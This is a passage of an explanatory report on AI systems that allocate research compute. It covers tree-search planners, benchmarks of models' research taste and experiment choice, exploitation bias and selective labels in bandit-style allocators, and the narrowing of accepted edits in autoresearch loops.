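The system stores written research plans in a tree. One model, the reflector, writes the plans, and a coding agent carries them out and receives a score. At each step, the system picks one plan from the tree by weighted random choice. If that plan is untested, the coding agent runs it. If it already has a result, the reflector reads the evidence and writes up to three new plans that branch off from that plan. Running plans and writing new ones share a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

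The weights are

tested plan: *Q*ᵅ

untested plan: (*R* √*P*)ᵅ

Here *Q* is the average score of a plan and the tested plans that grew out of it, *R* is the same average for the parent of an untested plan, and *P* is the reflector's prior for the untested plan, between 0 and 1. The exponent α is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget that remains, capped at 10. As the budget shrinks, α rises and exaggerates the differences between the weights, so the choice increasingly favors the plans with the highest weights.

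| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of each branch, scores 0.8 and 0.4 | Chance of each branch, scores 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% / 33% | 55% / 45% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% / 20% | 59% / 41% |
| 20% | 5 | 97% / 3% | 71% / 29% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% / 0.1% | 86% / 14% |

This follows the logic of the ten-block example, in which a slow trial was worth running early in a budget but not near its end. But the rule does the reverse of an upper confidence bound, which gives little-tested options a bonus. Since *P* can't exceed 1, an untested plan never gets more weight than its parent's average would give it. With a prior of 0.49, the plan gets 70 percent of that weight at the start of the budget and about 3 percent at the end.

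The system also prunes plans. If a new plan scores more than 0.05 below its parent's average, the system never selects it again. This saves effort, but one unlucky result can permanently rule out a branch, so the policy is not consistent in Lai and Robbins's sense.

In one task, the agent had to explain why separately trained neural networks learn to classify the same images early. The first plan scored 0.689. The reflector then proposed one branch on wrong labels and another on network architecture. The architecture branch led to tests with scrambled images and a score of 0.857. The system pruned one extension of the label branch and never ran a planned comparison of optimisers and batch sizes. A greedy loop modelled on autoresearch reached the same score but needed 30 attempts instead of 12.

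Across 12 such tasks, which all asked agents to rediscover published findings about AI, PrimeScientist's average score was 10.3 percent higher than the greedy loop's (0.774 against 0.702), with 50.6 percent fewer attempts. PrimeScientist scored higher on six tasks, lower on four and the same on two, with one search per task. Without its biggest win, its lead shrinks to 3.7 percent. The two systems' average scores were practically equal on seven of eight code-optimisation tasks, and each system led on two of four machine-learning competitions. There is stronger evidence that PrimeScientist needs fewer attempts, since it used fewer on 23 of the 24 tasks.

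Both systems had the same token budget, so the one that made fewer attempts did not necessarily use fewer tokens. In an analysis of the code-optimisation runs, planning used 38 percent of PrimeScientist's tokens. A lab would gain from doing more planning and fewer experiments if its experiments cost much more than the planning, as training runs usually do. However, Yu and colleagues did not match the two systems' GPU-hours.

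They also swapped out the selection rule while leaving everything else in place.

| Selection rule | Average score, eight tasks with GPT-5 | Average score, six tasks with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent rises as budget shrinks | 0.598 | 0.537 |
| Greedy (GPT-5-mini: exponent fixed at 10) | 0.563 | 0.507 |
| Exponent fixed at 3 | not tested | 0.452 |
| UCT, a version of UCB for trees | 0.551 | not tested |
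| Random | 0.546 | 0.502 |

The adaptive rule scored best with both models, but its margins are small for so few runs. The GPT-5 column has one search per task and rule, and the GPT-5-mini column has two or three. In the GPT-5-mini column, a fixed exponent of 3 scored 0.05 worse than both random choice (an exponent of 0) and near-greedy choice (10). One would expect it to score about as well as they did, since it lies between them. Unless moderate concentration is harmful, chance alone can move these averages by more than the adaptive rule's lead. The table is therefore weak evidence about which rule is best. The scores also don't show that keeping a tree of alternatives is enough by itself. On the same eight GPT-5 tasks, the greedy loop modelled on autoresearch, which has no tree, averaged about 0.584, higher than every rule in the GPT-5 column except the adaptive one.

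### Every run needs a score

Karpathy wrote that agents could work this way on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". All three designs depend on having such a metric. Their gains are better scores, scores reached sooner or fewer runs, all on benchmark tasks whose metric people had set in advance.

The condition is most restrictive on the 12 rediscovery tasks, which look the most like research. PrimeScientist's score on these tasks measured how well the agent's conclusions matched the published findings. The system received that score after every attempt, so it had feedback on how close it was to the answer when it chose where to search next. A lab with an open question has no reference answer and would need a proxy metric, and the 10.3 percent gain may not hold with one.

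In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) let the metric change during the search. Their agents designed programs to solve hard logic problems and wrote 42 functions to score those programs. The system combined the scores, giving more weight to functions that agreed with the rest, and used a UCB-style rule to decide which designs to develop. In a later comparison, a search with changing metrics produced a program that could solve most problems with 1,280 variables. With a single metric written by an expert, one search reached 2,560 variables and another only 640. A search made no progress when it used a poorly chosen fixed metric, the share of problems solved at a size the starting program could already mostly handle.

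An evolving metric is therefore possible, though not clearly better than a good fixed one. Zhang and colleagues still had to choose by hand a measure for comparing the searches, and they used the largest problem size that each could mostly solve. A lab choosing between work on a new architecture and work on interpretability has no comparable measure that covers both.

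## How well do AI systems judge which research is worth doing?

When no single score measures the value of both a new architecture and interpretability research, somebody has to judge which is the better use of compute. Researchers use the term *research taste* for the skill of choosing problems and experiments that turn out to be worth doing. It includes both choosing a problem and designing good experiments for a problem that someone else has set. Several groups tested AI models on these skills in 2026, and the models were much better at designing experiments than at choosing problems. Experiment design is also easier to measure, because its results show up quickly in a score.

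### Designing experiments for a given problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates experimental design from coding. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the result. The model then designs another experiment, and the process repeats until the model has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each has a numerical score.

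Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent and budgets but designed their experiments without AI help. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline and measured taste by how much compute it saved. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, which is like doing the expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from about 35 hours down to 9. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers differ greatly between tasks and there were only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one). The saving is in time on a single GPU running one experiment after another. A lab that runs dozens of experiments at once has fewer rounds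 in which to learn from results, so its saving could be different.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, relative to the expert's, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates are compatible if the last small improvements take most of the compute, because a slightly better score then corresponds to a large saving in compute.

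In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. An allocator that rarely made this check would mistake some lucky runs for progress and move compute towards them.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict an experiment's score before running it, since an experiment is not worth much compute if the allocator can already predict its result. They scaled each error by how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation between runs made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' average error was about halfway between these figures.

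None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may not reward invention. Most of the better submissions, from both people and models, combined known methods.

### Choosing the next step without a score

For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a version that hid the scoring rule and the validation scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, since the experts' results came from the version with scores. Even so, a fall of about half should concern labs that want to use these models on open questions. Both models built their own tests to replace the missing score, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score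 poorly.

The results are much less favourable on a biology benchmark that tests how AI agents choose experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) consists of 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. An agent receives the records that existed when the lab had to decide what to do, and must commit to a next step. Graders check its answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the lab decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria.

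Answers from the five agents tested met 47 percent of the criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21 percent of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, a compound that kills cells also strongly activated a signalling pathway, and nobody knew whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the experiment that would answer this but ranked it second.

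The agents often had the knowledge they needed. Reilly and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding one sentence to each that pointed it to the right evidence, and it got all five right. In the signalling task, the added sentence was an instruction to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. But whoever wrote that sentence already knew the answer, and a lab with an open question wouldn't know which hint to give.

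Opus 5.5 beat human experts in one test of experimental design and did badly in another. Feedback partly explains this. In TasteVal, a model can run a poor experiment, see the score and recover, while LabBench allows one choice and gives no result. LabBench also treats the lab's decision as the right answer, so an agent that chose a different but equally good experiment would lose marks. Its makers reworked tasks that an AI solver completed easily, which lowers the scores. Their company offers to produce such tasks commercially. The gap between identifying and choosing is more informative than the 41 percent, although the reworking may have affected the gap too.

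Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in research, using its own researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. In each session, a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Each model was given only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

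Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64 percent. The rise is meaningful because both models faced the same moments. The win rates themselves are much less informative, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human's choice could be improved on, and almost any competent second opinion would look good in those cases.

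According to a footnote, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time at 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. If a lab let Mythos Preview make every decision, and it won 64 percent of the time at detours and 20 percent at strong moments, it would beat the researcher more than half the time only when over two-thirds of the decisions were detours. It might still be useful as a second opinion, but nobody can tell during a session which moments will turn out to be detours.

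Another problem is that nobody ran the models' suggestions, so the judge knew the outcome of the researcher's step but had to guess the outcome of the model's. The judge was also a Claude model evaluating other Claude models.

### Screening proposals before they run

A lab might want an AI allocator to reject bad proposals before they use any GPU time. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the most basic form of this judgement, which is whether an experiment could properly test its own hypothesis. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They used the conference reviewers' soundness scores to label each proposal sound or unsound, leaving out papers with middling scores.

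When Ho and colleagues gave twelve models an ordinary prompt, the models approved on average 92 percent of sound proposals and 74 percent of unsound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved 36 percent of the sound proposals and 20 percent of the unsound ones.

Suppose the example lab receives 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are sound, and has the budget to run 200 tests. It picks the proposals to test at random from those the filter approves.

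| Filter | Approved | Sound proposals rejected | Sound proposals among 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 776 | 16 | 47 |
| Average model, strict prompt | 232 | 128 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 355 | 67 | 75 |

The ordinary prompt barely improves on having no filter. The strict prompt helps more but discards nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals. A lab that only wants a good set of tests this month should still prefer the strict prompt, though the loss could be much larger than the table shows if some of those sound proposals are the only ones in a neglected direction.

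The right prompt also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 was the best of the twelve with the ordinary prompt, approving 35 percent of unsound proposals and 75 percent of sound ones. With the strict prompt, it rejected every proposal. A lab that switched models without retesting its prompt could end up approving nothing.

In Foster and colleagues' knockout, the judge only has to say which of two candidates is better, so no one has to decide how strict it should be. But a knockout always produces a winner, even when all 15 candidates are unsound.

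Unlike the models, the conference reviewers had seen each paper's results, so some of their labels may reflect how an experiment turned out. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers relabel 327 proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 65 percent of the proposals that the researchers called unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so it is unclear how well a second expert would have done. Ho and colleagues also paired the hypotheses of 100 sound proposals with experiments that plainly didn't match them. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent, so the model could recognise severe flaws and was presumably missing subtler ones.

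Soundness is only a minimum requirement. A well-designed experiment can still answer a question that isn't worth 500 GPU-hours.

### Choosing the question

A compute multiplier measures progress on a problem already chosen, so it can't show whether that problem was worth the compute. Suppose an allocator with a multiplier of 2.3 picks a problem worth a third as much as the one a research director would have picked. If the value of the work grows in proportion to the compute it effectively receives, the lab gets 2.3 / 3, or about 77 percent, of the value the director would have produced with a multiplier of 1.

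Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they don't measure problem selection, but their forecasts depend on it. In one forecasting model, their figures raise from 51 to 88 percent the probability that better research taste alone would make AI progress keep accelerating. That result assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at designing experiments.

Evidence from political science suggests that AI models' ability to design convincing studies can improve at a very different rate from their ability to choose important questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, then asked each model 15 times to propose studies of American politics. Human and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without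 knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which answer would teach us more about something important.

GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers on design only 9 percent of the time, but almost every leading model released since January 2026 won more often than it lost. Most still lost on the importance of the question. According to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra won 93 percent of comparisons on design, but no OpenAI model won more than 50 percent on importance. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat the human baseline on that measure.

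Snyder's papers set a high standard because Hall and Myers chose them from a long career after other researchers had cited them heavily, while the models' proposals weren't selected this way. The human graders also didn't consistently agree about which questions were better, which is a larger problem. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality in such a field may not be a meaningful target. If so, a low score doesn't show that models have poor taste, and training them to score higher might only teach them what a particular group of graders likes.

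*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested choices within machine learning. It gave eight models the goal and results of a recent paper, along with two possible next directions. The paper's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. For a project on agents that search biomedical papers, for example, the choice was between giving the agents tools such as citation tracing and letting human experts correct the agents' decisions. Each model saw all 80 pairs, drawn from 19 papers, in both orders.

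| Model's choice over the two orders | Range across eight models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' direction both times | 45.0–67.5% | 25% |
| The other direction both times ("stable divergence") | 15.0–36.2% | 25% |
| Changed with the order | 12.5–28.7% | 50% |

The models weren't choosing at random, but agreeing with the authors requires very little judgement. A program that always picked the option closer in meaning to the project's description would match their choice on 80 percent of the pairs, more than any of the models did. A model that disagreed wasn't necessarily wrong, because the alternative was a real research direction and might have been better.

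A small human pilot was also inconclusive. Ten people made 95 choices on 23 of the pairs and picked the authors' direction 61 percent of the time. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table. When a model's answer changes with the order, it picks the authors' direction in one of the two orders, so we can count each such case as half an agreement. This puts the models' agreement rates at 55 to 76 percent, a range that includes the human result. Most participants had only a bachelor's degree, so experienced researchers might do better. In a similar test on AI safety proposals, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

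The models agreed with one another more often than chance would explain. On average, two models gave the same kind of result on 61.9 percent of pairs. Given each model's individual rates, independent choices would have matched on only about 40 percent. Two models both consistently rejected the authors' direction on 15.6 percent of pairs, more than twice the 7 percent expected from independent choices. The models may share a blind spot, or some authors may have recommended weak directions. Either way, a lab that uses a second model to check the first gets less independent evidence than it might expect.

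When the models disagreed with the authors, they often preferred to scale up an existing method or test it in more settings. In 47 of the 169 stable divergences, the model chose this kind of work where the authors had chosen another kind, and the reverse happened in only 9. This is weak evidence of a general preference, because Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust for how often each kind of choice was available. The 169 cases also came from only 45 pairs, so a single pair could count up to eight times. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have different preferences.

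A lab would have to fund both directions in each pair to find out which was better. At 5,000 GPU-hours per direction, testing all 80 pairs would take 800,000 GPU-hours, the example lab's entire research budget for eight months.

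## Why does a direction dropped early tend to stay dropped?

A lab choosing between two closely matched research directions usually runs a few pilot experiments and continues with the one that looks stronger. It rarely funds both just to learn which was better. Later runs will correct the estimate if the pilots overrated the chosen direction, but a dropped direction that was underrated stays underrated because the lab has stopped producing data on it. This asymmetry is central to exploitation bias.

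### One unlucky pilot

Suppose direction A is known to yield a gain of 1.0 per block of compute. Direction B yields 1.2 on average, but the lab doesn't know this, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1. The allocator runs pilots of B and drops it if their average gain is below 1.0.

| Pilots of B | Standard deviation of their average | Chance of dropping B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 42% |
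| 4 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 68 | 0.12 | 5% |

If each pilot were a typical 500-GPU-hour test, settling one comparison with 68 pilots would use a third of the example lab's monthly budget.

The risk is higher if the allocator reconsiders after every run. Suppose it continues with B only while B's running average stays above 1.0, and otherwise switches to A. After switching, it never returns to B, because runs on A don't change B's average. The chance that it has dropped B is 42 percent after one run, 69 percent within ten runs and eventually about 75 percent. Over 100 blocks, the lab loses an average of about 14 units as a result.

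If B really yields only 0.8, the first pilot still comes out above 1.0 in 42 percent of cases, but further runs lower the average. The allocator drops B after about four runs on average, losing about 0.8 units in total. The lab therefore loses far more by underrating a good direction than by overrating a bad one, even though the first pilot is equally likely to mislead it in either case.

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that this kind of failure is general. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, read all the reviews of two products, buy the one that looks better and add a review. A lab has the same structure if its agents read a shared log and each funds the direction with the best record. Almost all the customers can end up buying the worse product, even if each product starts with several reviews. Each choice is reasonable on the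 evidence available, but no customer has a reason to try the other product for the benefit of later customers. The losses shrink greatly if even a small fraction of customers are optimists who judge each product by its upper confidence bound.

### Averages that come out too low

An allocator can underrate a direction without dropping it entirely. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) found that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against risky and novel options. They called this general pattern the *hot stove effect*.

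Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the result to learners who still test a disappointing option, but less. In his example, an option's true value is zero and each result has a standard deviation of 1. The learner tests it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The final average has an expected value of −0.141 and falls below zero 58.7 percent of the time.

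Suppose a direction gets ten more results if its first two average +1, but only one more if they average −1, and that later results average zero. The overall average falls to about 0.17 in the first case but rises only to about −0.67 in the second, because the unlucky early results still make up most of the record.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for many options at once. The theorem applies to rules that meet two conditions. If a rule would choose an option, it must still choose that option if the option's average were higher and nothing else changed. The results of an option that the rule doesn't choose must also not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, no option's average is too high in expectation, and an option's average is too low in expectation whenever its own results affect how often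 the rule tests it.

Suppose an allocator tests two directions once each, then gives a third test to whichever did better. If each direction's true success rate is 50 percent, its recorded rate will average about 44 percent.

Greedy rules and upper confidence bound rules both meet the conditions, but Nie and colleagues found that the bias was smaller under a confidence-bound rule. In their simulations, that rule's estimate of the best option soon became accurate. Under the greedy rule, the best option's average stayed too low, because the rule sometimes kept choosing another option after the best one had a few unlucky low results.

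The bias goes the other way if a lab runs one pilot of each direction and looks only at the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, because picking the highest score favors lucky runs, but the lab will find this out when it runs the direction again.

Updating estimates correctly by Bayes' rule can't fully solve the problem. Denrell proved that if an allocator does this but gives more tests to directions that start well, then in standard cases it ends up with estimates below its prior for more than half of the directions. Its estimates are still unbiased on average across many directions, because a smaller number of estimates well above the prior balance out the low ones.

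### Results that exist only for funded work

A proposal that the allocator rejects outright has no results to average. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The standard example, discussed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), is bail. A court learns whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a detained defendant would have. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system therefore come from the system it is meant to improve.

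Suppose an allocator funds 200 of 3,000 proposals, and 60 of those 200 give useful results. Its success rate is 30 percent whether 1 percent of the rejected proposals would also have been useful (28 missed results) or 20 percent would have been (560 missed results).

A common way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the kinds of case that are rare in it. This fails if the allocator rejects every proposal of a certain kind, because those proposals produce no results to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail in this situation even when the data include everything that influenced the decision.

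The problem can also carry over from one allocator to the next. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model scores each case, and the decision-maker sees the outcome only if the score passes a threshold. The naive approach trains the next model only on accepted cases. A research allocator trained this way could learn which funded proposals had disappointed, but not which rejected ones would have succeeded.

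### Slow starters

Running more pilots reduces the effect of bad luck but doesn't help a direction that needs longer runs to do well. Labs often cut such directions off deliberately, because stopping weak runs early saves a lot of compute.

*Successive halving* is a simple way to do this. Suppose a lab has 16 training methods and a full run takes 16 hours. It trains all of them for one hour, keeps the better half, trains those until they reach two hours, halves the group again, and continues until one method completes the full run. This takes 48 hours of compute instead of 256.

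Suppose 15 of the methods reach about 60 percent accuracy after one hour of training and gain two percentage points each time training time doubles. The other reaches 50 percent in that hour and gains six points per doubling.

| Hours of training | Typical method | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 62% | 56% |
| 4 | 64% | 62% |
| 8 | 66% | 68% |
| 16 | 68% | 74% |

The slow starter is the best method by six points, but successive halving eliminates it after an hour. Repeating the one-hour run 25 times would only make the lab more confident in the wrong choice.

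*Hyperband* (Lisha Li, Kevin Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) reduces this risk by running several versions of successive halving with different starting points. Some start many methods on short runs, others start fewer methods on longer runs, and one gives each of its methods a full run. With a 16-hour maximum and halving at each step, Hyperband's standard formula gives 43 starting methods, 10 of which run for at least eight hours before the first comparison. If methods are assigned at random, the slow starter has about a 23 percent chance of getting one of those longer runs. In exchange, the lab tests fewer methods per hour of compute.

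A pilot can also mislead by leaving out something a method needs. The agents that ran five-minute and half-hour pilots for Foster and colleagues often simplified the candidates. Most simplifications to the training were harmless or even helped, but two led to much worse choices. One was removing the learning-rate schedule, which changes the size of a model's updates during training. The other was simplifying data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. The candidates' full versions often depended on these features.

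In Foster and colleagues' comparison, the agent that ran pilots progressed slowly at first because the pilots used up time. After 14.9 hours it was still behind the agent that only read the candidates, but it finished ahead after 24. A lab that dropped whichever agent was behind at the halfway point would have dropped the better one.

### Early leads in automated research

In *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, Yang and Cao (2026) compared four ways of searching for faster versions of programs such as an image blur or a ray tracer. The same language model proposed every change, and each method had 500 evaluations on each of 12 tasks, repeated with three random seeds.

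| Search policy | How it used its evaluations | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Improved 64 separate versions of the program, each on its own | Best final score on an encryption task, after long refinement |
| Beam | Kept the top candidates in each round and discarded the rest | Fastest start on several tasks |
| Tree | Followed promising branches of one search tree | Often caught up with or overtook beam later |
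| Evolutionary | Kept a varied population and built on the winners of small contests | Did best on tasks where many changes crashed the program |

No policy was best on every task. On the image blur and two other tasks, beam search had nearly levelled off while the other policies were still improving slowly. With more evaluations, tree and evolutionary search often matched or passed beam search. A lab that chose a policy by its results in the first 100 evaluations would tend to choose beam search, even if another policy would end up with better results.

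Yang and Cao argue that labs should judge a search by how quickly it improves as well as by its final result. Their measure is the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = (1/*N*) Σ *R*(*n*), summing from *n* = 1 to *N*

Here *R*(*n*) is the best score found in the first *n* evaluations, and *N* is the total budget. Suppose one search has a best score of 0 for the first 50 evaluations and 0.6 for the remaining 450, so its AUC is 0.54. Another has a best score of 0.2 for the first 350 evaluations and 0.8 for the last 150, so its AUC is 0.38, even though its final result is better.

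AUC is the right measure if the search might end at any moment, because it equals the expected final score when every stopping point is equally likely. It also makes sense if the lab uses the best program found so far while the search continues. If only the final result matters, an allocator rewarded on AUC will undervalue directions that start slowly, even if it maximises that reward perfectly.

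Since no fixed policy won everywhere, Yang and Cao designed a bandit called "fluid" that moves evaluations among up to 64 separate lines of work, or chains. It gives each new evaluation to the idle chain with the highest value of

*U*ₖ = ρₖ + *q*ₖ + ½ √(ln(*n* + 1) / (*n*ₖ + 1))

The first term, ρₖ, is the share of the chain's last five attempts that improved it. The second, *q*ₖ, is the chain's score as a fraction of the best score so far. The last is a UCB-style exploration bonus, based on the number of attempts on the chain, *n*ₖ, and the total number of attempts, *n*.

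Fluid had an average AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.718 for beam, both relative to the best score any policy reached on each task. Choosing the best fixed policy for each task in hindsight would have given 0.784. However, Yang and Cao designed fluid after seeing how the fixed policies did on these 12 tasks, then tested it on the same tasks, so it may do worse on new ones.

They write that the bonus prevents any chain from being starved of evaluations. However, it protects a weak chain only modestly. Near the end of the 500 evaluations, a chain with half the best score and no improvement in its only five attempts has a *U* of about 1.01. The leading chain has about 1.16, even if it has also stalled and has had 60 attempts. The weak chain still gets some turns because up to 32 evaluations run at once and the leaders are often busy.

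If a chain other than the leader keeps stalling or crashing, fluid restarts it, usually from a strong program saved earlier in the search. It also resets ρₖ to ½, so the chain's past failures don't count against it. The chain still receives compute, but its earlier idea may be lost.

### Old choices become labels

An allocator's past choices can also distort the data that a lab uses to evaluate or train the next one. Foster and colleagues tested their judge on 1,000 pairs of candidates from an earlier greedy search. They labelled each pair using the scores of everything the search had built on each candidate, to give credit to candidates that start badly but are easy to improve. They acknowledge that the labels still favour candidates with good early scores, because the search had followed those up more.

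Suppose two candidates are equally promising, but the search made ten follow-up attempts on the first and one on the second. The best result will come from the first candidate 10 times out of 11. Even if the second candidate's attempts are better by half a standard deviation on average, the first will still be labelled better about 81 percent of the time. A judge could then score well against these labels by predicting which candidates the old search would have followed up more.

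Foster and colleagues used these labels to develop and evaluate their judges, not to train any model's weights, and they base their main claims on the full 24-hour runs. A lab that trained an allocator on such labels would teach it to favor the same directions as the old search. Its choices would then produce the next set of labels.

### When giving up is right

A lab may still be right to drop a good direction. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even an optimal learner can settle on the wrong option for good. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes his model, in which a seller chooses among a fixed set of prices without knowing how demand depends on them, and may never find out even if it follows the best possible policy. Economists call this *incomplete learning*, and it depends on the seller valuing later profits less than earlier ones.

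In a variant of the earlier two-direction example, A still yields 0.5 units per block and B still has a 20 percent chance of being good, but a good B now yields 4 units in half of its blocks and nothing in the others. If there is a 10 percent chance after each block that the programme ends, the best policy is to give up on B after three empty blocks. A good B yields four times as much as A on average, but one time in eight it starts with three empty blocks and is permanently dropped. If the chance of the programme ending is only 1 percent per block, the best policy is to wait for six empty blocks, and a good B is dropped only one time in 64.

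Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, make the same case for budgets with a fixed end. A policy that keeps exploring pays for it throughout the budget, while a greedy policy loses heavily only when it settles on the wrong option. They therefore keep the greedy rule but make it slower to give up, by scoring each option as

(successes + α) / (tests + β)

α and β are the numbers of imaginary successes and tests added to each option's record. Raising them makes the policy exponentially less likely to settle on a worse option, but also makes it spend longer on bad options before dropping them. In simulations, the policy with well-chosen values matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading methods.

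With α and β both set to 10, interpretability's first-month record of 3 useful results in 30 tests scores 0.325. This ranks it second among the lab's four directions, above reinforcement learning at 0.314 and training data at 0.289. A purely greedy rule would have ranked it last.

One abandoned success is therefore not evidence of exploitation bias. The lab has to ask whether the allocator dropped the direction sooner than the lab's own prior and time horizon justified. In the example with a 10 percent chance of ending, a B that has produced three empty blocks still has a 3 percent chance of being good. After one empty block, the chance is 11 percent. If the lab re-tested a random sample of the directions its allocator had dropped, about 3 in 100 should be good. If 11 in 100 were, the allocator would have been dropping directions too early or starting with too low a prior. The re-tests would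 have to run long enough for directions that start slowly to catch up, or the lab would wrongly reject them again.

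## Does AI selection narrow the range of research?

An allocator can leave a lab with a narrow portfolio even when each choice is sensible, because each proposal it accepts may be a version of the last. The lab might not notice this in its logs, where every experiment looks different. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) looked for this narrowing in loops like Karpathy's autoresearch, where an agent edits a program and keeps the edits that improve a score.

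### Different edits, same idea

Claude Opus 4.7 proposed edits for up to 500 rounds on each of four tasks: pretraining a small language model, training a model to follow instructions, training one to solve maths problems, and improving a program that prompts a model to answer questions. He et al. measured the variety of the accepted edits in four ways.

| Measure | How it works | Change during the run |
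|---|---|---|
| Surface variety | Compares the text of the last 20 accepted edits, pair by pair | Almost none (0.66 to 0.68) |
| Clusters of meaning | Groups one-sentence descriptions of each edit's purpose and counts the groups with a recent member | Fell by 50 to 70% |
| Spread over categories | Sorts edits into nine kinds, such as optimiser or architecture | Fell from the equivalent of 5.8 equally common kinds to 3.3 |
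| Similarity to published work | Compares each description with the closest of 1.1 million paper abstracts | Rose from 0.60 to 0.72 |

The cluster figures cover all four tasks, and the others come from the instruction-following task. He and colleagues found the clusters by turning each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then grouping nearby embeddings. The spread over categories is measured by Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each category's share of the edits. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the equivalent number of equally common categories.

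In the pretraining task, the first 50 or so rounds produced a broad mix of edits. By round 200, 74 percent of accepted edits changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings, often by tiny amounts, such as extending a warm-up period from 200 steps to 220. A simple program that inspected the code found a similar share, 71 percent, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's reading of the edits.

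He and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a feedback loop. A language model proposes familiar kinds of edit most often. Small adjustments also improve the score more reliably than structural changes, which often make it worse. The accepted edits then appear in the agent's history, and it proposes more like them.

Suppose 60 percent of an agent's proposals adjust settings and 40 percent change the model's structure, and the loop accepts 30 percent of the adjustments but only 10 percent of the structural changes. Adjustments will make up 82 percent of the accepted edits. If the next proposals follow that mix, adjustments will make up 93 percent of the next accepted edits. Interpretability's share of the example lab's compute shrank in the same way. Under these acceptance rates, the share of structural changes shrinks even if the largest possible improvement is structural.

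### Has the agent found what works?

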